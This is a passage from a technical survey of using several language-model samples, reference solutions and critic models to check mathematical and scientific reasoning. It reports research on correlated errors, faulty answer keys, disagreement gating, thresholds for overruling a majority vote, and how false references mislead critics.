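Fermi questions are probably close to the worst case for averaging. The models were fairly small and ran with their reasoning modes off, and an estimate has fewer exact intermediate results to check than a proof or a calculation. The figure of 1.1 votes therefore shouldn't be applied to mathematics, but the cause of the dependence is the same as in the trap example.

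#### Problems that defeat every model

The trap example assumes that 10 percent of problems defeat every sample. Chen measured the corresponding figure for groups of different models. If a share π of the problems defeats every model, and each of m models fails independently with probability α on the rest, the chance that all are wrong is

π + (1 − π)αᵐ

As the group grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only π. In Chen's tests, all 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2 percent. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models gave only about 2 percent. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models failed the same 5.

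How often every model was wrong depended heavily on the question format. When GPQA questions had four options, at least one of the 52 models chose correctly on each, perhaps by guessing. When 18 models had to write their own answers to 79 of the questions, they were all wrong on 10. Five models graded these answers. The count falls to 3 if one grader's approval is enough to mark an answer correct, and rises to 19 if all five must approve.

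These figures overstate the danger to a critic in one respect. Chen counts a problem as a joint failure even if the models give different wrong answers, in which case the critic would still see a disagreement. In Kohli's tests, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items but gave the same wrong verdict on only 29 of them.

The test conditions may also have raised the rate in mathematics. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6 percent on these problems, while Zhao and colleagues got 92 percent on MATH by taking a majority vote among answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. Chen left out models built to reason at length. Strict grading or answers that were cut off may also account for some of the failures.

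### Faulty answer keys and ambiguous problems

If an answer key is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly appears to make the same mistake. This looks just like a trap, so some of the measured correlation between models' errors comes from errors in the answer keys.

On benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, faulty answer keys can account for most of the apparent errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a manual check of such benchmarks. On one of them, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9 after the researchers removed or corrected faulty questions. Almost every model still made real errors on almost every benchmark.

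Mistakes in answer keys also spread, because new benchmarks reuse old questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors from GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, into later benchmarks, where one bad label can appear in many generated variants. It also finds questions with no single best answer, for example because two options are the same or the answer depends on a convention.

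In the trap example, suppose half of the traps are really problems with a wrong answer key, on which all the samples are right. A unanimous answer from three samples is then right with probability (0.424 + 0.050) / 0.524 = 0.90 instead of 0.81. The adjustment could matter a good deal on the hardest questions, since Yeadon and colleagues found many faulty answer keys among their physics questions.

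If a problem has two defensible readings, solutions can agree because they all rest on the same one, and calling them wrong only means that the problem's author intended the other. The critic should then report the ambiguity instead of an error. Ding found six questions that GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models got wrong, including one where every model answered D and the key gave B. This pattern could come from a shared misconception, an ambiguous question or a faulty key, and only re-examining the question can show which.

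#### Shared errors that survive an audit

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, checked every apparent error that two models made on 100 trivia questions. They corrected three or four verdicts for each model. For example, the answer key credited Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam tennis titles, but the model's answer of eight was right. They also dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed. This left nine errors for one model and eight for the other. In four of the nine and two of the eight, three further samples from the same model all repeated the wrong answer. There are very few of these shared errors, but mistakes in the answer key don't explain them.

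Larger studies found similar results. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 percent of their questions as having a possibly wrong key, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5 percent. Kohli separately analyzed the items on which at least 80 percent of people agreed, where ambiguity should matter least. The nine judges were worth 2.7 votes on these items, slightly more than on the full set. For the programming problems, Chen kept only those whose known solution passed the grader, which guards against a broken grader.

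*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that a model's repeated judgments of the same item were strongly correlated in every setting examined. The paper acknowledges that it didn't audit the human labels, so it may count some human labeling mistakes as model errors.

#### Finding shared errors without a key

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ask two models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is greater. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about at least one, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error.

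The check misses an error when the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The check then proves 6 shared errors and misses 4. In tests of models' written verdicts, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check detected between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors.

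A critic could use the same check on a step that all the solutions share, by asking whether there are 17 multiples of 6 up to 100 and then whether there are fewer than 17. A contradiction would be a good reason to redo the calculation, though consistent answers would prove little.

### From final answers to steps

Nearly all of these measurements concern final answers or verdicts on single claims. A critic has to judge steps, and we can only infer how far these results apply to steps.

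Agreement on a step may be stronger evidence than agreement on an answer for one reason and weaker for another. An intermediate result can often be wrong in many ways, so two solutions with independent errors are unlikely to produce the same false value, which is a reason to trust a step they share. But solutions based on the same misreading of the problem, as most were for the tax-law question about Alice and Bob, may agree from the first line, and the misreading may look like a simple restatement.

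Agreement on later steps may also add less evidence than it seems to. If two solutions share a false third step and then reason correctly, they will agree on steps 4 to 10 as well. Those seven matches follow from the third step and provide no further evidence that it is right. A critic should therefore count the independent ways solutions reach a claim rather than the matching lines.

Studies of final answers also miss some shared errors. If two solutions reach the right answer despite the same false step, these studies count them as two successes. Two solutions can also share an early error but end in different answers because one makes a second mistake. The correlation between errors in individual steps could therefore be higher or lower than the published correlations.

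Researchers could measure this directly by asking experts to mark the first error in several solutions to each problem, then counting how often two flawed solutions go wrong at the same claim. Goel and colleagues call for similarity measures for free-text reasoning, partly so that researchers can study the supervision of individual steps.

### Making references less dependent

Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and rewording the prompt are the easiest ways to vary references, but neither makes them much more independent. In Kohli's tests, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes with the standard prompt and 2.17 with either a reworded prompt or a higher temperature. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that temperature changed the error of a group's estimate by about 1 percent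 at most.

#### Other model families

Using different models helps more, but how much depends on the test. On the Fermi questions, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two samples from one model and 0.59 between samples from two different models. Thirty samples are therefore worth 1.65 independent votes instead of 1.1. Tan and colleagues report a larger difference. Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time on some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B repeated that error just as consistently on only 9.6 percent of them. However, their definition of a match is strict, and some of the difference may arise because the Llama model is much larger and is right more often.

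Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. The most closely correlated pair among Kohli's judges was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Pairs from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies.

For a critic, a lower correlation matters only if it makes shared errors rarer. Gorbett and colleagues give the rate at which two models both accept a false claim as

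p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' rates of accepting false claims. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Across 15 open models, choosing the second model from another family reduced r from 0.36 to 0.26. These figures come from simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations.

If both models accept 30 percent of false claims, that change reduces shared errors from 16.6 to 14.5 percent. If r stays at 0.36 but both models improve to accept only 20 percent, shared errors fall to 9.8 percent. In the actual data, shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent across families, and they rose slightly with another kind of classifier. A more accurate reference may therefore help more than a more unusual one.

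Mixing models can lower accuracy if some are much weaker than others. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models and found that, on average, a majority vote did worse than the best member of the group. When the models were about equally accurate, three of them beat three samples from the single best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points on hard multiple-choice questions. On MATH-500, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with each model's own group, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

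#### Other methods and tools

A reference solution that uses a different method may avoid the candidate's error, as in the divisibility problem. But using a different method doesn't prevent a mistake made before the methods diverge, such as reading "at most" as "at least".

Much less has been measured here than for model families. The closest evidence is from Fortuna and Bertalanič, who gave each member of a group its own instructions for approaching an estimate. The group's error fell, but the improvement was not statistically significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons. Their test also concerned estimates, so it doesn't show how often an algebraic and a geometric solution to the same problem share an error.

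Tools are another plausible source of independence that these studies didn't measure. A short program that lists the multiples of 6 up to 100 will find 16, even if the models make rounding mistakes when working in text. Its errors have different causes from theirs. But a model still has to write the program. If it misunderstands the problem, the program will answer the wrong question, and three references that run the same incorrect program will still agree.

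## When a critic should overrule the majority

Suppose three of four solutions to the divisibility problem answer 66 and one answers 67. A critic judges only the lone solution to be sound. The three matching answers are some evidence for 66, even if the solutions' errors are correlated, and the critic makes mistakes too. Whether to believe the critic or the majority depends on how reliable each is. Agrawal and colleagues turned this comparison into a numerical test and tried it on small models.

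### Checking only when solutions disagree

In this system, one model, the solver, writes four solutions, and a checking model compares them only if their answers differ. This rule is called the *disagreement gate*. In a single call, the checker quotes the facts each solution uses, finds where the solutions diverge, and judges each solution sound or flawed. It also records whether each method's required conditions hold, and classifies each error as a misused fact, an unsuitable method or a miscalculation.

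A fixed rule then chooses the answer. A solution passes if the checker judged it sound and marked no misused fact or violated condition. If only one solution passes, its answer is chosen, and if several pass, whichever of their answers has the most votes is chosen. If none passes, the majority answer stands. A single passing solution can therefore overrule any majority, so the rule is safe only if the checker seldom judges a wrong solution sound.

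### How reliable the verdict has to be

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. New evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*. For a "sound" verdict, this is

Λ = P(judged sound, if the solution is correct) / P(judged sound, if it is wrong)

A checker that passes 80 percent of correct solutions and 20 percent of wrong ones has a pass-rate ratio of 4. A checker that passes everything has a ratio of 1, so its verdicts give no information about which solutions are correct.

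The votes supply the starting odds. On a set of grade-school problems that Agrawal and colleagues used for development, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8 percent of the time, and an answer with one vote 9.7 percent. The odds are about 3.5 and 0.108. Agrawal and colleagues let a verdict overturn the vote only if it lifts the challenger's odds above the majority's starting odds:

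Λ > (odds of the majority answer) / (odds of the challenger) = 3.5 / 0.108 ≈ 32

When the leading answer has two votes and the challenger has one, the bar is 9.7. In a two-two tie it is 1.

This test is stricter than necessary because it raises the challenger's odds without lowering the majority's, although at most one of the two answers can be right. Take 1,000 three-to-one splits in which the lone answer is right 97 times and the majority 778 times. A checker that passes 80 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones would pass the lone solution in about 78 of the 97 cases where it is right and about 78 of the 778 where the majority is right. A ratio of 8 between the two pass rates is therefore enough to break even, assuming the checker is equally likely to pass a wrong lone solution whether or not the majority is right. For a two-vote leader, the same calculation gives 5.3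 instead of 9.7. The higher thresholds still make sense as a safety margin for a system that should rarely replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Self-checking and independent checking

Agrawal and colleagues tested the procedure on GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench, with solvers of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They also altered every problem, sometimes so that the obvious method would give a wrong answer. The independent checker was gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model.

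| How the system chose an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of four | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Solver checks its own solutions | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b checks them | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b judges them in free form | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Perfect choice among the four | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The independent checker was 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the vote. Across 2,918 cases, it corrected 148 wrong majority answers and replaced 4 right ones with wrong ones. When the solver checked its own solutions with the same prompt and the same rule, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points, though the 2.2-point drop was not statistically significant.

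The likelihood ratios explain the difference. On GSM8K, the self-checking solvers judged 57.0 percent of correct solutions sound, but also 36.5 percent of wrong ones, for a ratio of 1.6. On MATH-500 the ratio was 1.3. Neither ratio is high enough to overturn any vote except a tie, even under the more lenient thresholds of 8 and 5.3. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratios were 47.5 on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench.

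On MATH-500, the strict bar for overturning a three-vote majority was 27.9, well above the checker's 11.8. The checker still overturned five such majorities and was right every time. That is a very small sample, but it fits the argument that the strict bar is too high.

The self-checking solvers often looked at the right part of the problem but misread it. In one altered problem, Sara earns "$4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first 4 times". The solver copied this clause word for word, then approved a solution that counted pay for every mowing. Agrawal and colleagues examined 41 self-checks of problems altered to defeat the obvious method. In 83 percent of them, the solver discussed the altered condition but still approved the solution that misused it. Making a critic quote the problem therefore doesn't ensure that it will catch a misreading, especially one it tends to make itself.

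The gpt-oss-120b model had also helped select the altered problems and had solved every one included in the test, which could have inflated its results. On the original problems alone, it still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points over the vote.

#### Strength or independence

The checker was larger than the solvers, came from a different model family and had more training in reasoning, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found some evidence that family matters. They defined a verifier's gain as the accuracy of the solutions it accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy. If a solver is right 60 percent of the time and 75 percent of the accepted solutions are right, the gain is 15 points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked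 solutions from other families. Models also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more like their own.

Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models already do much of the checking while solving, which leaves few errors that a second check by the same model can find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions but in 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, reports that verifiers favor their own answers more strongly when those answers are wrong.

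Self-checking can still work if the model is good enough at telling its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write many solutions to multiple-choice questions and then rank sets of eight. Its top-ranked solution was right 69.0 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a majority vote. The vote may have been weaker than usual, because the prompts nudged the model to consider a different option in each sample.

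### Keeping the votes in the count

Ji and colleagues' results also show when overruling the majority is a mistake. On questions where between an eighth and five eighths of the model's solutions were right, following the judge's ranking scored 7.9 points higher than the majority vote. On questions where more than five eighths but not all were right, it scored 3.2 points lower than the vote, because the judge sometimes rejected a correct majority.

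Accuracy was highest, at 71.0 percent, when Ji and colleagues combined the votes with the judge's ranking by giving more weight to votes from higher-ranked solutions. A correct solution could then win with few votes if the judge ranked it highly, but a single mistaken ranking was less likely to defeat a large majority. The likelihood-ratio test similarly requires stronger evidence against an answer with more votes.

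The judge's advantage over the vote also shrank as the number of solutions grew. It was 13.5 points with two solutions and had disappeared by 14 to 16. With more solutions, the majority is more reliable on ordinary questions, but the judge has to rank more wrong solutions below the right one.

### Structured and free-form judgments

A simpler, free-form prompt did better than the structured form that Agrawal and colleagues had expected to be the source of the gain. With the simpler prompt, gpt-oss-120b received the same solutions and instructions to work out which one, if any, was correct. This beat the structured form by 0.6 points on GSM8K, 3.7 on MATH-500 and 9.2 on JEEBench, and it used fewer tokens.

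The structured form lost because the checker accepted fewer of the correct solutions as the problems got harder. It judged 86.7 percent of them sound on GSM8K, 60.8 percent on MATH-500 and 25.0 percent on JEEBench. The majority answer stands when no solution passes, as happened in 612 of the 694 JEEBench cases where the solutions disagreed. A looser decision rule didn't help, because the checker had already labeled the solutions flawed.

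These rejections matter more when the task is to find the first error than when it is to choose an answer, where a needless rejection often does no harm. A critic that needlessly rejects a solution would report an error that doesn't exist and, under this prompt, quote a step as the first flawed one. If all the rejections on JEEBench were mistaken, such a critic would find fault with three quarters of the correct solutions.

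However, some of the rejections may have been right. The study counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right, and more than half of the JEEBench problems are multiple choice. A small model could easily choose the right option after a false step. Without labels on the steps, it's impossible to tell how many of the rejected solutions contained a real error.

The study offers only indirect evidence on whether the checker describes errors accurately. For some altered problems, ignoring the altered condition led to a known wrong answer. On GSM8K, the checker classified 75.6 percent of the solutions with that answer as misusing a fact, compared with 55.7 percent of the wrong solutions to the other problems. The difference was not statistically significant on the other two benchmarks. Agrawal and colleagues didn't compare the first flawed steps the checker quoted with human labels, so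 their gains in choosing answers don't show that it located errors more accurately.

### What the disagreement gate lets through

The gate saves a lot of computation on easy problems. On GSM8K, it skipped the check in 74.1 percent of cases, so checking added 43.6 percent to the tokens used for sampling. Without the gate, it would have added 168 percent.

| Benchmark | Cases the gate skipped | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
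|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 867 of 1,170 | 2.0% |
| MATH-500 | 375 of 976 | 4.0% |
| JEEBench | 78 of 772 | 46.2% |

On JEEBench, 36 of the 78 unanimous answers were wrong. Skipping them did not lower the system's accuracy, because it could only choose among the answers it had, and here it had just one. A critic could still have found the false step in each solution. The gate therefore suits answer selection better than error detection, because it skips errors that all the solutions share.

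How many errors the gate misses depends on the solver as well as the problems. With three larger solvers, of 24 to 72 billion parameters, only 1 of 1,082 unanimous GSM8K answers was wrong. Anyone planning to use the gate should first measure how often unanimous answers are wrong on similar problems with known answers.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) studies a similar gate for judging computer code. Seven models vote on whether a program is correct, and the result of running a few tests can replace one vote. This can change the outcome only when the vote is four to three, so the system needs to run the tests only in those cases, 16.2 percent of the total. Replacing a vote from the majority side in those cases raised accuracy from 82.4 to 85.6 percent, but the method could not correct the 370 of the panel's 569 wrong decisions that had wider margins. Ignoring the panel and following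 the tests in every case gave 87.6 percent accuracy.

### Which solutions are hard to check

A checker's likelihood ratio changes with the problem and the solver. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Variation in Verification*, a separate study from the one on verifier strictness. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Each model then judged solutions from all 15, one at a time, without a reference.

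#### Harder problems

Verifiers accepted fewer correct solutions as the problems got harder, but how well they rejected wrong solutions showed no clear trend. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on a hard problem they could reject a correct solution because their own was wrong. In a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts on hard problems, 39.1 percent of the mistaken rejections contained an error in the verifier's own working.

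In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the color Alice moved, so the probability is 1/3. GPT-4o counted only one of those two balls, which should have given 1/6, but it got 1/5 and rejected a correct solution.

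#### Stronger solvers

The solver's ability mainly affected how many wrong solutions the verifier caught. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often contradict themselves or get basic arithmetic wrong. In one solution, Llama-3.1-8B stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that an odd sum was impossible. A stronger model's mistake, such as a missed case, is more likely to leave the argument consistent and without obvious errors.

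Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 percent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, so its likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.32, or about 3.1, even if it accepted every correct one. It accepted 83 percent of the wrong solutions from Qwen3-32B, which lowers the limit to 1 / 0.83, or about 1.2. A verdict that could break a tie between Llama's solutions would be almost useless for Qwen3's. The high ratios that Agrawal and colleagues measured may therefore depend on their small solvers, and a critic's ratio would need to be measured again on frontier models' solutions before it was used on them.

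#### Stronger verifiers

Models that solved more problems were generally better verifiers, but the relationship varied with difficulty. It was close to linear on medium problems. On hard mathematics problems, verification accuracy (the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected) leveled off at about 65 percent. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest problems, yet their verification accuracy differed by about 10 points. A model that can solve a problem may therefore still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's solution.

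Replacing a weak verifier with a strong one therefore helped least when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when the solver was strong. Two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before judging also caught fewer errors from stronger solvers, although they caught more errors as the problems got easier. The models in this study are old, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current verifiers.

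### Letting the stronger model solve the problem

If a stronger checker is available, it could also solve the problem itself, which might make the weaker model's solutions unnecessary. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss-120b alone on their problems, so it isn't clear how much the checker gained from reading the solutions and how much from knowing the answer.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, ran a similar comparison on 150 competition problems. They took a majority vote over 16 solutions from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and replaced its answer if enough of eight solutions from the stronger Qwen3-30B agreed on a different one. The DeepSeek model got 69.6 percent right by itself, and accuracy rose to 83.6 percent when five matching solutions from Qwen3-30B were enough to overrule it. But a simple vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B solutions got 84.0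 percent right, so the 16 solutions from the weaker model took extra computation without improving accuracy.

The stronger model never read the weaker one's solutions, so this tests a second opinion rather than a critic. Zhou and colleagues compared solving and checking more directly on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. GPT-4o alone was right 95.2 percent of the time. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B wrote the solutions and GPT-4o filtered them, accuracy was 95.4 percent, and GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens per solution instead of 482. Checking therefore saved computation but didn't meaningfully improve accuracy. The small model reached 93.8 percent without help, so neither approach had much room to do better.

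A critic has to say where the given solution went wrong, so knowing the right answer isn't enough. This affects how to read studies of answer selection, because a checker can pick the right answer by solving the problem itself, without finding the false step in the other solutions.

#### More reasoning or a program

When Ma and Zhang drew the eight further solutions from the original model, the threshold of five matching answers overruled the vote in only 1 percent of cases. When the vote was wrong, the new solutions usually disagreed with one another, and in 31 percent of these wrong votes at least five of them repeated the wrong answer.

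Programs did better, even though the same models wrote them. Each program had to compute the answer, for example by searching through the possibilities, and the system then ran it. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight programs repeated the wrong answer in only 11 percent of cases. With a threshold of six, programs corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and spoiled no correct ones.

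Part of the difference arose because many programs produced no usable answer and so couldn't agree on a wrong one. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of running the code. Even so, a critic seems to have better grounds for overruling the majority when a model writes its own programs than when the same model reasons through the problem again.

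## What a wrong reference does to the critic

A critic may receive a single reference labeled correct, but such labels are wrong fairly often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, cites wrong reference solutions for 11 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval and mistakes in about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon and colleagues corrected the reference answers to 14 of their 79 physics questions, then gave critics both true and false answers to see how their verdicts changed.

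### What a true answer adds

Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step. Physicists labeled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labeled all 237 in a five-round exchange, although GPT-5.5 had written a third of them. The lead author settled the differences without seeing which side had proposed which label.

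In 95.6 percent of cases, the physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was right, and in 79.3 percent they agreed on whether the solution contained an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4 percent of the time, compared with 15.1 percent for random choices. A critic that misses the labeled step may therefore have picked one that a physicist would defend.

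Eight critics, ranging from older open models such as Qwen2.5-72B to Claude Fable 5, read the solutions. The references were final answers without any working. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions in which the critic reported an error and the share of error-free solutions that it passed.

| What the critic received | Balanced accuracy | First error located exactly |
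|---|---|---|
| The solution, one step at a time | 61.4% | 19.6% |
| The whole solution | 63.7% | 26.1% |
| The same, with the true answer labeled "unverified" | 71.2% | 29.1% |
| The same, with the true answer labeled "known correct" | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| Its own earlier verdict, then the answer labeled "known correct" | 78.3% | 41.8% |

With the trusted answer, critics reported an error in 83.6 percent of the flawed solutions but named the right step in only 37.9 percent. The share of flawed solutions in which they named a step after the first error also rose, from 20.9 to 34.7 percent. This would happen if critics worked backwards from the wrong answer, much as the critics trained by Tang and colleagues often rejected only the last step.

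A program could score well on detection by comparing answers alone. Suppose it reports an error whenever the candidate's answer differs from the reference's, without reading any steps. It would catch the 83 solutions with wrong answers, which are 77.6 percent of the 107 flawed ones, and pass every error-free solution. Its balanced accuracy would be 88.8 percent, well above the critics' average, even though it wouldn't locate any errors.

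#### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The 24 solutions that reach the right answer through a false step are a better test of whether a critic checks the argument, because comparing answers can't expose their errors. In one case, the task was to count the values below 14 in a certain spectrum. The model wrongly inferred that the nonzero values come in identical pairs. Two of them are about 11.79 and 11.85, which are different but both below 14, so the count was still right.

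On these solutions, the trusted answer did not clearly help. On average, critics reported an error in about 44 percent of them with the answer, down from 52 percent without it. With so few solutions, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 20 percentage points to a gain of 3. On solutions with wrong answers, the same information raised detection by 30 points. Qwen3-32B then caught 96.2 percent of them and Fable 5 caught 98.8 percent, although Fable 5 was far better without the answer.

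A matching answer seems to have made critics more lenient. Among solutions with right answers, they passed more of the error-free ones but also more of the flawed ones. Balanced accuracy on this group rose only from 58.6 to 59.7 percent.

These results apply to final answers and may not hold for worked references. A full solution to the spectrum problem could list 11.79 and 11.85, which would contradict the claim that the values are identical. The critic would then have a specific conflict to check, even though the final answers agree. Srivatsa and colleagues found that full references improved localization for most models, but every candidate in their test was flawed, and the models had that information.

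The 24 labels are also less certain than most. The lead author had to settle 16 of them, and people who already know that an answer is right may overlook subtle errors in the reasoning behind it.

### Certifying a wrong answer

Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution unchanged and replaced only the answer labeled "known correct", to separate the effect of the answer from that of the reasoning. They did this in two ways, with seven of the eight critics.

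In the first, the critic read a flawed solution and received that solution's own wrong answer as the reference. In the divisibility problem, the critic would read the candidate that counts 17 multiples of 6 and answers 66, with a note that 66 is known to be correct. Across 82 such solutions, critics reported errors 65.9 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when given no answer.

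A wrong reference even made the critics miss errors they had found without one. In 177 cases, a critic with no reference answer had located the first error exactly. The critics passed only 2 of these solutions when given the true answer, but 98 (55.4 percent) when given the candidate's own wrong answer.

In the second intervention, the critic read an error-free solution and received another model's wrong answer to the same question. For example, it might read reference C from the divisibility problem, which correctly answers 67, with a note that the right answer is 66. Across 50 such solutions, critics reported errors 58.0 percentage points more often than when given the true answer. Of the 199 new reports, 165 (82.9 percent) blamed a step inside the argument instead of the conclusion. A reader would see a step number and a specific objection, and might not realize that the false answer had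 prompted the objection.

| Critic | Balanced accuracy with no answer | Flawed solutions: change from true answer to candidate's own | Flawed solutions: change from no answer to candidate's own | Error-free solutions: change from true answer to another model's wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.4% | −78.7 | −64.1 | +65.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.5% | −72.0 | −57.3 | +63.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 63.2% | −79.3 | −26.8 | +72.0 |
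| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.5% | −81.5 | −58.5 | +66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.0% | −74.4 | −24.4 | +72.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.8% | −56.1 | −23.2 | +45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5% | −19.5 | −18.3 | +20.8 |

The last three columns give the change, in percentage points, in how often each critic reported an error. Even the strongest critics reported far fewer errors when the prompt presented the candidate's wrong answer as correct. Fable 5's rate on the flawed solutions fell from 83.3 percent without an answer to 19.2 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 84.1 to 26.8 percent. With the wrong answer, both critics reported errors less often than any other critic did without an answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed least because it reported errors in almost everything it read.

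Some of this deference is reasonable, as Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge. When the reference was true, 24 of the 154 solutions that matched it contained an error, while all 83 that conflicted with it did. A critic that relies on the label should therefore treat a solution whose answer conflicts with the reference as more likely to contain an error. But a conflict doesn't show which step is wrong. The prompt required a step number whenever the critic reported an error, and gave no instructions for cases where the critic judged an error likely but couldn't locate it.

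Yeadon and colleagues labeled the false answer "known correct" in both interventions. They did not test false answers labeled "unverified", which would be closer to giving a critic an unchecked solution from another model.

### False solutions in physics marking

A reference solution gives the critic more to check than a bare answer, so a false solution might be easier to notice. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks. The models marked the answers without a solution, with the official one, and with a false one.

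DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the official ones in one of five ways, such as reversing a sign, doubling the main number or multiplying it by ten. Most of the questions were worth only one or two marks, so many of the solutions were probably short. The changes also targeted the answer, so the test didn't cover long, carefully argued solutions with a mistake in the middle.

| Marker | No solution | Official solution | False solution |
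|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Average of the five marks | 12.7% | 8.3% | 31.6% |

The figures give the average difference from the human mark, as a share of the marks available. Every model marked less accurately with the false solution than with no solution. The errors were largest on good answers. On the 652 questions where the human markers had given full marks, the false solution lowered an answer's mark by about 29 to 60 percent, depending on the model.

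Averaging the five models' marks hardly helped, because the false solution shifted them all in the same direction. On five questions worth more than one mark, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer. Adding critics therefore does little to protect against a false reference if they all receive it, even when their errors would otherwise differ.

Even with the false solution, Gemini still tended to give better answers higher marks, though many of the marks were much too low. The rank correlation between its marks and the human ones was 0.744, compared with 0.845 without a solution.

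The prompt probably increased the deference. It told the models to be strict and to mark by comparing work with the solution, though it also allowed credit for other correct methods. The models had to reply with only a mark, so they couldn't write out their reasoning first. In a small pilot, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason before marking reduced its marking error both with the official solution and without any solution, but the pilot didn't include false solutions.

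#### Correct references can cause false alarms too

Even the official solutions made the models reject some correct answers. All five models gave zero to 9 fully correct answers when they had no solution, and to 12 when they had the official one. In one case, all five rejected an answer of 9.361 yards because the textbook gave 9.4.

The problem is greater when many different responses are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge that looked for factual errors in summaries of news articles. When the judge had only the article, it wrongly flagged about 31 percent of the correct sentences as errors. When it also had a correct human-written summary as a reference, it flagged 70 percent of them, apparently because it relied mainly on the reference, and a sentence could be true to the article but missing from the reference. The paper concludes that a reference helps when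 only one answer is acceptable and does harm when it is one of many acceptable answers.

A mathematics problem can also be solved in many ways, so even a correct worked solution can mislead a critic about a candidate solution that uses another method.

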